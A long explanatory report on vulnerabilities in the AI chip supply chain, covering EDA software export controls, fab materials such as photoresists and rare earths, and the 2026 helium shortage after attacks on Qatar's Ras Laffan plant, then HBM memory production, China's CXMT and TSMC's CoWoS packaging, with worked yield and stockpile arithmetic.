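Designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn a description of what a chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors and wires. The software then checks that signals arrive on time and that the layout follows the foundry's rules. The three largest vendors, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, are all based in the United States, though Siemens EDA is German-owned.

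In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department told these companies that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in early July, after the two governments reached a trade deal that also covered Chinese exports of rare earths.

Losing access to chip design (EDA) software would have little immediate effect on a fab, which can keep making existing designs from the masks it has. Design teams can continue until their software licences expire, but after that they would struggle to finish new chips. Even a working copy becomes less useful over time, because each new manufacturing process needs updated software and rules. China has its own vendors, such as Empyrean, and is redirecting money from its $47.5 billion state chip fund towards design software as well as lithography.

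## Specialised materials and gases

A fab can withstand a ban on new machines much more easily than the loss of its gases, chemicals or blank wafers. Most of the roughly 300 materials a fab may need fall into five groups.

| Group | Use in a fab | Main producers | How long it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers and quartz | Wafers carry the chips; quartz crucibles hold the molten silicon they come from | Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea for wafers; United States for the purest quartz | A year or more if sealed |
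| Photoresists | Take the pattern from the lithography machine | Japan | Months, often refrigerated |
| Process gases | Etching, deposition, cooling and laser light | United States and Qatar for helium; many countries for others | Weeks for liquid helium; much longer for most others |
| Wet chemicals | Washing and etching wafers | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany | Months |
| Metals | Wiring, polishing, lasers and machine parts | China for gallium, germanium and rare earths | Indefinitely |

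### Purity and approval times

Chipmakers need far purer materials than other industries do. Suppliers describe purity by the number of nines in the percentage. Grade-A helium is at least 99.997 percent pure, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) summary *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026), so it can contain up to 30 parts per million of other gases. The "6N" helium that fabs buy is 99.9999 percent pure, with at most one part per million of other gases. Silicon for wafers can reach eleven nines, or one foreign atom in 100 billion. Stray atoms would interfere with the ones that fabs implant on purpose.

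In January 2019 a batch of photoresist with a faulty ingredient ruined wafers at a TSMC fab in Tainan, and the company expected to lose about $550 million of revenue that quarter. The batch came from an existing supplier, which helps explain why fabs are so reluctant to try new ones.

Before a fab accepts a new source of a material, its engineers analyse samples, run test wafers and compare the yield with the existing material's. A leading-edge wafer spends three months or more in the fab, so two consecutive rounds of tests take at least half a year. Reliability tests on the finished chips take additional time. A country could therefore have a factory making a chemically correct product and still be many months from using it.

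### Wafers and quartz

Wafer makers melt pure silicon in a crucible, touch the surface with a seed crystal and slowly pull the seed upwards. The silicon solidifies around the seed as one large crystal, which they slice into wafers and polish. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make roughly half of the world's wafers.

The crucible slowly dissolves into the melt, so it has to be very pure too. Much of the best quartz for crucibles comes from two companies' mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped production at both companies in September 2024. They resumed within weeks, and stocks further down the chain prevented a wafer shortage, but a year-long closure would be much harder to withstand.

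Blank wafers are cheap to stockpile. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 231,000 wafers for logic and memory. At an assumed $150 each, the blanks would cost about $35 million, less than 0.1 percent of the whole site's cost.

### Photoresists and wet chemicals

A photoresist is a mixture of polymers, light-sensitive molecules and additives, and its maker adjusts the recipe for a particular wavelength and often for one customer's process. Four Japanese companies, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, lead the market, and Japan makes nearly all the resist for EUV. In 2024 a Japanese state-backed fund bought JSR. Resists degrade within months, so a stockpile has to be replaced constantly and can't cover a long cut-off in supply.

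Wet chemicals include hydrofluoric acid, which removes silicon oxide, and the sulphuric acid and hydrogen peroxide that clean wafers between steps. These substances are common, but they are hard to purify and to keep clean in transport. They are also dangerous to ship and store in bulk, which is a good reason to make them near the fab.

In 2019 Japan began requiring a licence for each shipment to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, photoresists for EUV and a polyimide used in displays. Korean fabs kept running, partly because Japan continued to approve some shipments. By early 2020 a Korean company, Soulbrain, could make hydrofluoric acid of the required purity in volume. Photoresist took longer. Another Korean company, Dongjin Semichem, reportedly passed Samsung's tests for an EUV resist in December 2021, almost two and a half years after the restrictions began. Japan lifted the restrictions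 in March 2023, but it still has the legal power to require licences.

### Metals and Chinese export controls

A shortage of gallium or germanium would affect the equipment around accelerators, since gallium compounds go into the lasers for optical links and into some power converters, and germanium goes into optical fibre. It would not stop a logic fab directly, because an accelerator's logic dies are mostly silicon. Chip fabrication depends more directly on rare earths. Cerium oxide polishes wafers, yttrium coatings protect the inside of etching machines, and other rare earths go into the magnets that move wafer stages.

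Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina for aluminium, and most germanium comes from zinc ore or coal ash. A rise in the price of germanium won't lead a zinc smelter to process more ore. Higher prices can lead more refineries to install recovery equipment, but that takes time, and China already produces 99 percent of the world's gallium.

China has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023. It banned sales of both to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban in November 2025 until 27 November 2026. It has also required licences for seven rare earths since April 2025. In October 2025 it announced much broader rules, which covered foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths and subjected advanced chipmaking uses to case-by-case review. It has suspended those rules too, until 10 November 2026. In January 2026 it banned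 exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces and their suppliers.

A one-year suspension gives foreign buyers time to build up stocks, but not a supply they can plan on. Buying through other countries may not help much either. The United States imports rare-earth compounds and metals from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia, but USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026) notes that some of their raw material came from China.

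### What helium does and where it comes from

In 2026 a war, rather than an export ban, caused the most serious disruption to the supply of fab materials so far by cutting off about 30 percent of the world's helium. An etching machine works at very low pressure, with almost no air to carry heat away from the wafer, so the fab blows helium across the back of the wafer (Chan, 2026, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*). Helium conducts heat about six times as well as air and doesn't react with anything in the machine. Without it, some parts of the wafer would get hotter than others and etch at different rates.

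Fabs also use helium to carry reactive chemicals into deposition machines and to find leaks, since its tiny atoms pass through gaps that stop other gases. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports that helium also cools EUV machines, and that helium use per wafer is rising as fabs use more EUV.

Helium forms underground when uranium and thorium decay, and some of it collects in the same rock as natural gas. It makes up well under 0.1 percent of Qatar's gas, too little to be worth extracting on its own. But a liquefied natural gas (LNG) plant already cools the gas to about −162°C, which liquefies the methane. Helium stays a gas until −269°C, so the plant can collect and purify what is left. Qatar therefore produces helium only while it produces LNG.

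Exporters ship helium as a liquid in insulated containers that have no refrigeration. Heat slowly leaks in, and after 35 to 48 days the liquid has warmed enough for gas to escape through the pressure valves. A full container waiting outside a closed strait will therefore lose its cargo. About 200 containers, each worth around $1 million, were stuck in the Middle East in March 2026, and the industry had few spares to collect helium elsewhere.

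### The loss of Qatar's supply

Qatar's state gas company stopped production at its Ras Laffan complex on 2 March 2026 after Iranian drone attacks. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out. Damage from more strikes on 18 and 19 March cut the company's annual helium exports by 14 percent, and the company expected repairs to take years, according to Chan.

According to Goodin, Qatar produced 63 million of the world's roughly 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025. The damaged equipment accounted for about 9 million cubic metres, or 5 percent of world supply. Most of the shortage therefore came from undamaged plants that stood idle and ships that couldn't pass the strait, and that supply can return much sooner.

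Its return has been slow. In mid-June a person familiar with the plant said its undamaged parts could reach full output within a month, according to gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026). But an attack hit a Qatari tanker in the strait on 7 July, and the next shipment went through at the end of that month, according to The National's *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker attack* (2026). By early November LNG loadings were about half their pre-war level, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026). *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began despite disruption* (Rahman, 2026) reports a projected 3.3 million tonnes for the month, a wartime high. Helium travels in separate containers and may be recovering more slowly. On 6 November, Marketplace's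 *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) still described about 30 percent of the world's helium supply as cut off.

Helium spot prices doubled within three weeks of the shutdown and had tripled by October, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* (2026). Spot sales normally make up only about 2 percent of the market, so most buyers saw smaller increases. DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reports that Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30 percent from July.

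Other producers then began to protect their own supplies. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April, and China followed with a temporary export ban on 10 July (Hsiao, *China's temporary helium export ban*, 2026). China produces less than 2 percent of the world's helium, so the ban mattered less for its effect on world supply than as a sign of China's fears about its own supply. China imports more than 83 percent of its helium (Liu, *Medical scans and chips*).

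On 23 October the United States designated helium a critical material, which makes more federal financing available to producers. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Designates Helium as Critical Material to Strengthen American Manufacturing* (2026) says limited refining capacity and slow permits hold back American output. New plants take years to build, so the designation will do little for the current shortage.

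### Why fabs kept running

No fab appears to have cut output because of the helium shortage. Hutcheson's *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production after ten weeks. In June the German chipmaker Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported no effect on their operations. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) found no broad disruption in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan by the end of July. In November a chemist who spoke to Marketplace had heard of no plant closures, although one of the three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, was rationing deliveries.

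Some of this evidence comes from companies that want to reassure investors, and a small cut at an older fab might never become public. But a large cut at TSMC or Samsung would be very hard to hide, because their customers were already short of chips.

The helium supply shock did chipmakers little harm, largely because they could afford higher prices. Helium accounts for less than 1 percent of the cost of making a wafer, according to TrendForce's *Decoding Impact* (2026), so even a tripled price would add less than 2 percent. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, expected to lose about half a percentage point of margin in each quarter. A Moody's analyst told Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, that chipmakers could outbid nearly all other buyers. Gas companies also tend to put chipmakers and hospitals first when they ration supplies.

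Chip companies use about a quarter of the world's helium. If supply falls from 100 units to 70 and they still get all they want, everyone else gets 45 units instead of 75, a cut of 40 percent. Stored helium made the actual cut smaller, but the fabs' supply was still secure partly because laboratories, welders and other users got less.

A shortage is also an easier test than an embargo. When helium was scarce, a rich buyer could still get it by paying more, but the main suppliers may refuse to sell to a country under embargo at any price.

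The fabs might also have coped at the expense of some customers. S&P Global's *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing* describes the main danger as a gradual shift of scarce capacity towards the most profitable chips. AI accelerators would be among the last chips affected, but servers also need cheap chips to control power and cooling, and a shortage of those can delay a data centre too.

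### Stocks and Taiwan's dependence on Qatar

The buffer-time formula roughly estimates how long fabs could have lasted without new suppliers. If a fab has 60 days of stock and loses 30 percent of its supply, the stock lasts 60 / 0.30 = 200 days. If it loses 65 percent, the stock lasts 92 days.

South Korea got 64.7 percent of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Estimates for Taiwan vary widely. *Under Qatar's Shadow* (TrendForce, 2026) cites a report that about 30 percent came from Qatar and another 30 percent from the United States. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports at nearly 88 percent in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier.

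The lower figure may count helium by the seller's nationality. Air Products, an American company, was getting some of its helium from Qatar, and such a count would treat that helium as American. The lower figure may also describe only some companies' contracts. Including other rare gases, such as neon, krypton and xenon, doesn't explain the difference, because Qatar is not a significant exporter of them and including them should make its share look smaller. Recycling inside Taiwan doesn't explain it either, because it would reduce the Qatari and American shares in the same proportion. The import figure seems more reliable and is safer to plan with.

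| Buyer | Stock | Supply lost | Buffer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, lower estimate of dependence | 60 days | 30% | 200 days |
| TSMC, higher estimate | 60 days | 88% | 68 days |
| Korean memory makers, smaller stock | 42 days | 65% | 65 days |
| Korean memory makers, larger stock | 180 days | 65% | 277 days |

Chipmakers' helium stocks are also uncertain. TrendForce reports that TSMC has more than two months' supply and the Korean companies have about six months', while a consultant cited by Tom's Hardware said chipmakers can store only about six weeks' worth. Some of the larger figures may include helium that gas suppliers hold for the chipmakers.

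Containers already at sea in March added several weeks to all these times. Even so, if TSMC depended on Qatar as heavily as Taiwan as a whole did, its stock would have run out by about mid-June. TSMC said in June that it expected no significant impact, so if it was that dependent, it must already have found other supplies. Six months of stock would have lasted the Korean companies until about December without any replacement supplies.

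### Recycling, reserves and new suppliers

A fab can capture helium after use, purify it and use it again. TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of its helium, according to Hutcheson. At 85 percent recovery, a fab buys only 15 units for every 100 it uses, so 60 days of purchases need only as much storage as nine days of purchases would without recycling.

Samsung started later, and TrendForce reports that its system runs on selected lines and would reduce total use by about 18.6 percent if Samsung installed it on all of them. If Qatar's 65 percent were lost, this modest saving would make a fab's 60-day stock last 130 days instead of 92, because the fab would draw on it at 46 percent of normal use instead of 65 percent.

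Large reserves need underground storage. Salt caverns can hold helium for years as a compressed gas, which avoids the losses that occur when liquid helium warms and boils off. In 2025 Linde opened a cavern in Beaumont, Texas, with room for more than 3 billion cubic feet, or about 83 million cubic metres. That is more than Qatar produces in a year. Air Products drew on a cavern in Beaumont to supply its customers during the shortage. A country without suitable geology would have to rent space abroad, where the host government could block deliveries.

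The United States used to own such a reserve. Congress ordered its privatisation in 2013, and the government completed the sale of the federal helium system to Messer, an industrial gas company, in 2024 (McDermott and St. John, 2026, *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*). The government now has no helium stockpile. Private storage still helped chipmakers in 2026, but its owners decide who gets the gas. A government would need a contract or emergency powers to keep domestic fabs supplied.

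Asian chipmakers replaced Qatari helium mainly with helium from the United States. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that by July the United States was the three countries' largest source of helium and other noble gases. Samsung and SK Hynix signed additional long-term contracts with Linde and Air Products, which both get most of their helium from the United States.

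These contracts protect the buyers against another closure of Hormuz, but make them more dependent on the United States. World production in 2025 had a concentration index (HHI) of about 3,200, measured by country. Without Qatar, the index rises to 4,700. If Russia and China also stop exporting, it reaches 6,600, and the United States accounts for 80 percent of what remains. American exports were only 38 million cubic metres in 2025, well below Qatar's output. In a longer crisis, American and Asian fabs might compete for the same gas, and the US government would be able to decide who got it.

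Algeria and Canada are possible backup sources of helium, but together they produce just 17 million cubic metres a year. Russian helium is under American and European sanctions, and Russia's large Amur plant is running well below capacity. Even when helium is available, moving containers and approving new suppliers can take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Buyers might do better to fund new plants in several countries before the next shortage.

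### Neon in 2022 and stockpiles for other materials

Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of DUV lithography machines. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukrainian companies purified roughly half of the neon that chipmakers used. The invasion forced the two largest to stop production. Prices rose many times over, but fabs kept running by using stockpiles, recycling neon and buying from new suppliers.

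Imported neon is easier to replace than imported helium because any country can extract neon from air, using plants similar to those that supply oxygen to steelworks. South Korea began domestic production after the 2022 shortage, but few countries have fully used this option. The United States imported 52 percent of its neon in 2025, up from 33 percent in 2021, and almost all its krypton and xenon, according to Goodin.

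The helium shortage also led South Korea to examine 14 chipmaking materials and types of equipment whose supply depends heavily on the Middle East. One was bromine, which is used in etching; 90 percent of it came from Israel. The same war could have interrupted helium and bromine supplies at once and threatened the imported gas that Taiwan burns for electricity. Reserves sized for the loss of one material at a time may therefore be too small.

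The materials that are easiest for governments to stockpile aren't always the ones whose absence would affect fabs first. In early 2026 the United States announced Project Vault, a reserve that USGS describes as focused on rare earths, lithium, nickel and similar metals. A warehouse can hold those metals for decades, but photoresist would spoil within a year, so a government would have to pay a supplier to maintain fresh stock or keep an approved second factory ready.

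## High-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and substrates

A fab with all its machines, gases and chemicals produces only bare logic dies. Making an accelerator also requires stacks of fast memory, a packaging plant to join them to the logic dies, and a substrate, the small multi-layer board that carries the finished unit. In 2026 memory was in short supply almost everywhere, and Nvidia dies made in Arizona were still going to Taiwan for packaging.

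### Why logic needs fast memory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest kind of model, the accelerator has to read every parameter from memory for each token. Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 60 gigabytes. An H100's memory delivers about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so reading the parameters once takes

60 / 3,350 ≈ 0.018 seconds

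The arithmetic, at about two operations per parameter, takes 0.00006 seconds at the chip's peak speed. With one user, the logic sits idle more than 99 percent of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. At about 300 users, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters.

Ordinary server memory might deliver 400 gigabytes a second. Each token would then take 0.15 seconds, and the operator would need 2,500 simultaneous users to keep the logic busy. Each user's conversation also takes up memory, so the operator would probably run out of memory before reaching that number.

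A few designs avoid HBM by storing the model in memory circuits on the logic die. The first chip from Groq, an American company, held 230 megabytes, so the model in this example would need about 260 chips. A country that chose such designs would need far more logic wafers, which are also scarce.

### How manufacturers build a stack

HBM gets its speed from the number of its connections. An ordinary memory module exchanges data over 64 wires, while a stack of HBM3E, the predecessor to the newest generation, HBM4, uses 1,024. Signals travel up through the stack in through-silicon vias (TSVs), narrow holes that the fab etches deep into each memory wafer and fills with copper. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) describes a Chinese design with about 3,000 TSVs in each layer.

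After testing the dies, the manufacturer glues each wafer face down to a temporary carrier and grinds its back, thinning the wafer from about 775 micrometres to 50 or less, which is thinner than a sheet of paper. The grinding exposes the ends of the copper columns. Disco, a Japanese company, makes most of the world's machines for this step.

The manufacturer then adds tiny solder bumps, cuts the wafer and stacks the dies on a base die, which directs data in and out of the stack. SK Hynix melts the solder throughout the stack and injects resin to fill the gaps. Samsung and Micron put an adhesive film between the layers and press each die down with heat. Finally, the manufacturer tests the whole stack at high temperature and full speed. SK Hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, so the leading Korean memory maker now depends partly on a Taiwanese fab.

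Nobody can take a bad die out of a finished stack. If each layer has the same chance p of surviving, and failures are independent, a stack of n layers has a yield of

stack yield = pⁿ

| Chance that a layer works | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% | 19% |

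A manufacturer that stacked untested dies from a line with a 90 percent yield would lose nearly three-quarters of its twelve-layer stacks. Testing dies before stacking removes the bad ones, but thinning and bonding can still break good dies, and a single failure then wastes the other eleven. Designers add spare through-silicon vias (TSVs), which rescue some stacks.

### Why three firms dominate

In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took 50 percent of worldwide HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). The two South Korean firms together held about 83 percent of the market. Micron is American, but it has made most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan.

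The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, according to CNAS. Memory chips from different makers are largely interchangeable, so in a glut buyers choose the cheapest. Companies tend to order new fabs when prices are high, but the fabs open years later, often all at once, and prices collapse. These cycles bankrupted one producer after another, and the survivors are wary of expanding too quickly.

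The HBM market is harder to enter than the market for ordinary memory because accelerator designers test each manufacturer's stacks before accepting them. Even Samsung, long the world's largest memory maker, reportedly passed Nvidia's tests for its twelve-layer HBM3E only in 2025, about a year and a half after developing it.

### Why HBM uses so many wafers

HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. Part of the difference arises because TSVs and the circuits for its many connections take up area that could have held memory. The rest comes from yield lost in stacking.

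The earlier example of a one-gigawatt site assumed HBM dies of 120 mm², or 528 per wafer, with 60 percent ending up in working stacks. Suppose that an ordinary die with the same capacity measures 60 mm² and has a yield of 90 percent. A wafer then holds about 1,092 of them, and the ratio of usable dies is

(1,092 × 0.90) / (528 × 0.60) ≈ 3.1

HBM's larger dies multiply wafer use by about 2.1, and its lower yield multiplies it by 1.5. Manufacturers can improve yield with practice, but the extra area is part of the design, so HBM would use about twice as many wafers even if no stack ever failed.

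### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory makers were losing money in 2023 and cut their investment in new fabs that year and the next. Demand from AI then grew much faster than they expected, and AI now accounts for most of the demand for DRAM. CNAS reports that the total bandwidth of HBM in use has risen more than fourfold a year, partly because each generation of accelerators carries more HBM. Makers used to get much of their growth in output by fitting more memory on each wafer, but that progress has stalled over the past decade.

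Moving wafers to HBM reduces the total amount of memory the industry makes. Suppose HBM, which takes 3.5 times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, goes from using 10 percent of DRAM wafers to 25 percent. Ordinary memory output then falls by 17 percent and total output in gigabytes by 12 percent, even though the fabs process as many wafers as before.

Phones and laptops need the ordinary memory that high-bandwidth memory production displaces, and their makers can't easily design products without it. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 percent in 2025. Prices of flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, rose by more than 300 percent because AI servers need a lot of that too. In May 2026 CNAS cited forecasts that the personal computer market would shrink by 11 percent that year and the smartphone market by 13 percent.

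The outlook had worsened slightly by December, when the market researcher IDC expected shipments of both to fall by about 14 percent and the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29 percent. Cheap phones are the most affected, with IDC expecting about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

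A government that wants to buy memory for a new fleet of accelerators will find much of the supply already committed. IDC estimates that supply agreements and committed AI orders take about half of the industry's capacity. Some of the rest is unavailable at any price because other buyers have it under contract. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030. That may be too pessimistic, since memory makers are investing heavily again and have often overbuilt after a shortage, but the new fabs will take years.

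### China's attempt to make HBM

China made very little HBM when the United States tightened controls on sales in December 2024. Its accelerator makers have relied on stocks from before the controls, according to Wccftech's *China CXMT ships out pivotal HBM3 samples to Huawei*, and on unofficial channels, where HBM can cost several times the normal price.

China's main hope for domestic HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which has about 10 percent of the world's DRAM revenue. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that CXMT sent Huawei samples of HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, but then ran into problems and delayed the product to the second half of 2026. By the end of August it was making HBM3E in small quantities. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were testing it and hoped to use it in products in 2027, according to Reuters'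 *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips*.

In the newest evidence on yield, relayed by Popa, two people told Reuters in late October that 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E works, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT's HBM3E performs more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 and will probably cost more than foreign stacks. CXMT still expected to begin limited production within two months. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, attributes this to China's memory shortage and the limits on its equipment imports.

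HardverFokusz.hu gives separate figures that help to locate the problem. The yield seems to be about 30 percent in the fab and 70 percent in stacking and the steps after it:

0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21

This is close to its overall figure of 20 percent. For CXMT's eight-layer stacks, a 70 percent stacking yield implies that about 95.6 percent of layers survive, which is poor but workable. The memory dies are the larger problem, but stacking losses would grow with taller stacks. At the same survival rate per layer, the stacking yield for twelve layers would be 59 percent.

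Low yield raises the cost of Chinese HBM more than it limits the quantity. If CXMT also gets 528 dies from a wafer and a quarter of them end up in working stacks, each wafer produces about 16 stacks. Huawei's reported plan for 600,000 Ascend 910C accelerators in 2026, at eight stacks each, would then take about 24,000 wafers a month. With SK Hynix's yield, it would take fewer than 9,000. Analysts generally put CXMT's total capacity at more than 200,000 wafers a month, so it could spare 24,000 if the state accepted the expense and the loss of ordinary memory. Machines for TSVs, thinning and bonding may be a tighter limit, and nobody has published how many CXMT has.

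For now, Chinese accelerator makers can't get enough advanced memory to raise output, according to Popa. Huawei, Cambricon and two others raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent in September as memory became more expensive. If memory is the bottleneck, better yields at SMIC would not give China more accelerators.

SK Hynix began volume production of HBM3 in mid-2022 and of HBM3E in early 2024. CXMT is therefore almost three years behind by product name and more than four by performance, roughly matching the three to four years that analysts cited by Wccftech suggest. Other Chinese companies are also working on HBM. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next Ascend chips would use HBM of its own design. JCET, a packaging company, has shown a package meant to deliver 960 gigabytes a second from each stack, compared with about 1,200 for good HBM3E.

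### How CoWoS joins memory to logic

A circuit board can't carry thousands of wires between a logic die and a memory stack, because its wiring is far too coarse. TSMC's CoWoS process puts a layer of much finer wiring, called an interposer, between the chips and the substrate. In the original version the interposer is a slab of silicon, which TSMC makes like a very simple chip:

1. The plant etches deep holes in a silicon wafer, fills them with copper and adds several layers of fine wiring on top.
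2. It tests the logic dies and places them on this wafer beside the HBM stacks. Tiny solder bumps connect each chip to the wiring below. This is the "chip on wafer" step.
3. It fills the gaps under the chips with resin and moulds more resin around them, so that the assembly behaves as one piece.
4. It grinds the back of the wafer until the copper appears, adds larger bumps and cuts the wafer into separate units.
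5. It solders each unit to a substrate, the "on substrate" step, then fits a lid that spreads heat and tests the finished accelerator.

Large interposers are hard to make because they exceed the area that a lithography machine can print at once. Nvidia's recent accelerators avoid the need for one large piece of silicon by using an interposer with small silicon bridges, set in a layer of resin, that carry the finest wiring.

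A packaging failure is expensive because it happens late in production and destroys working parts. TSMC's CoWoS yields are above 98 percent, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). At a 2 percent failure rate, packaging the 417,000 accelerators for the one-gigawatt site in the earlier example would waste about 400 logic wafers and 2,600 memory wafers. A newcomer with an 80 percent yield would waste about 5,000 logic wafers and 32,000 memory wafers. Few accelerator designers would trust a new plant with scarce HBM until it had shown good results on cheaper parts.

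CoWoS capacity limited accelerator production in 2023. TSMC has expanded it quickly since then, and CNAS cites a description of supply as "tight but easing". Packaging can still limit individual companies. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because Google could not get enough CoWoS capacity.

### Why Arizona's dies still go to Taiwan

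In July 2026 TSMC made some of the first dies for Nvidia's GB300 accelerator in Arizona, on its 4 nm line. The dies still had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, according to a Taiwanese press report relayed by Saleem (2026) in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nd Arizona Fab Reportedly to Install 3nm Gear in 3Q26* (2025) reports that Arizona's first dies for Apple, Nvidia and AMD made the same trip a year earlier. Since then Foxconn has built a factory for GB300 servers in Houston. A die can therefore be made in Phoenix, packaged with Korean memory in Taiwan and installed in a server in Texas.

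The 20,000 wafers of accelerator dies for a one-gigawatt site are easy to ship, since they weigh less than three tonnes. But if Taiwan were cut off, the United States would have no CoWoS plant to finish the GB300 dies made in Arizona. Intel has advanced packaging in New Mexico, but it is based on Intel's own silicon bridges, so Nvidia would have to adapt its design and test the result, which would probably take many months.

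Sources give both 2028 and 2029 as opening dates for American packaging, mostly because they refer to different plants. Amkor, an American packaging company, expects to complete its first building near Phoenix in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, according to 3D InCites' *Expands Investment to $7 Billion* (2025). TSMC's plant is due later. Kevin Zhang, a TSMC executive, told Reuters reporters Nellis and Cherney in April 2026 that the company aimed to have CoWoS in Arizona "before 2029". Taken literally, that means by the end of 2028, although their report gives the date as "by 2029".

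Press reports from 2025 disagree on the schedule for TSMC's US packaging plants. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Fast-Tracks 2nd AZ Fab in U.S. Push* (2025) has construction of a packaging plant starting in 2028, while DQIndia's *TSMC reportedly fast-tracks US packaging plants for 2H26 construction, 2028 production* has production starting by that year. TSMC began early construction in 2026, so the TrendForce report is outdated. According to GeekRadar, TSMC had still not specified by early December 2026 which chips its Arizona packaging lines would handle or when.

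Amkor's earlier date may not help with the GB300. DQIndia cites a report that TSMC would do the chip-on-wafer step in Arizona and leave the on-substrate step to Amkor. In that case, Amkor could not finish an Arizona die until TSMC's packaging plant opened, unless the die first went to Taiwan for the chip-on-wafer step. However, TSMC announced in 2024 that an agreement between the companies named CoWoS among the technologies Amkor might use. In June 2026 they signed a 10-year agreement under which TSMC will buy packaging from Amkor, but their announcement gives no volumes or dates (TSMC and Amkor, 2026).

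A planner should therefore assume that large accelerators will depend on Taiwanese packaging until 2029. Reaching high volume elsewhere will take longer. Amkor (2026) plans a second phase that would nearly triple its clean-room space in Arizona, but does not expect to complete it until the end of 2029. TSMC is also building far more packaging capacity in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the small city of Taibao is becoming one of the world's largest advanced packaging bases.

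These plants would still need memory from abroad. SK Hynix is building an HBM plant in Indiana, planned to open in 2028, but the plant will stack and package memory dies that the company makes in South Korea.

### Substrates, insulating film and glass cloth

A packaging plant also needs a supply of materials, which TrendForce described in 2025 as just as crucial as the plant itself. The most complicated of these is the substrate. Its maker starts with a stiff core of resin-soaked glass cloth and adds thin layers of insulating film to both sides. The maker drills holes through each layer with lasers, then plates copper into the holes and over the surface to form wiring. A large accelerator's substrate can have around 20 wiring layers, and one bad layer ruins the board, much as one bad layer ruins a memory stack.

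| Input | Leading suppliers | Recent shortage | Possible replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulating film | Ajinomoto (Japan), more than 95% of the film for high-performance processors | Tight supply during the substrate shortage of 2021–22 | Sekisui Chemical (Japan); newer Taiwanese and Chinese makers |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo (Japan), about 90% | Since 2025 | Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya Plastics (Taiwan); Grace Fabric (China) |
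| Finished substrates | Ibiden and Shinko (Japan), Unimicron and Nan Ya PCB (Taiwan), AT&S (Austria) | 2021–22 | Chinese makers for simpler types; glass-core substrates |

Ajinomoto, a food company best known for the seasoning MSG, developed the film in the 1990s from its work in amino-acid chemistry. Substrate makers have since designed their processes around it. A rival film has to bond to copper, drill cleanly and stay flat through repeated heating, and an accelerator designer would have to retest the whole package after switching. Ajinomoto plans to raise its capacity by about half by 2030. The film is hard to stockpile in large amounts, as photoresist is, because it leaves the factory only partly cured, needs cold storage and keeps for only months.

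Glass cloth controls how much the substrate expands. Silicon grows by about 3 parts per million for each degree of warming, while a board with ordinary glass cloth might grow by 15. Soldering heats both by roughly 220°C. Across a package 50 mm wide, the difference is

50 mm × 220 × (15 − 3) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.13 mm

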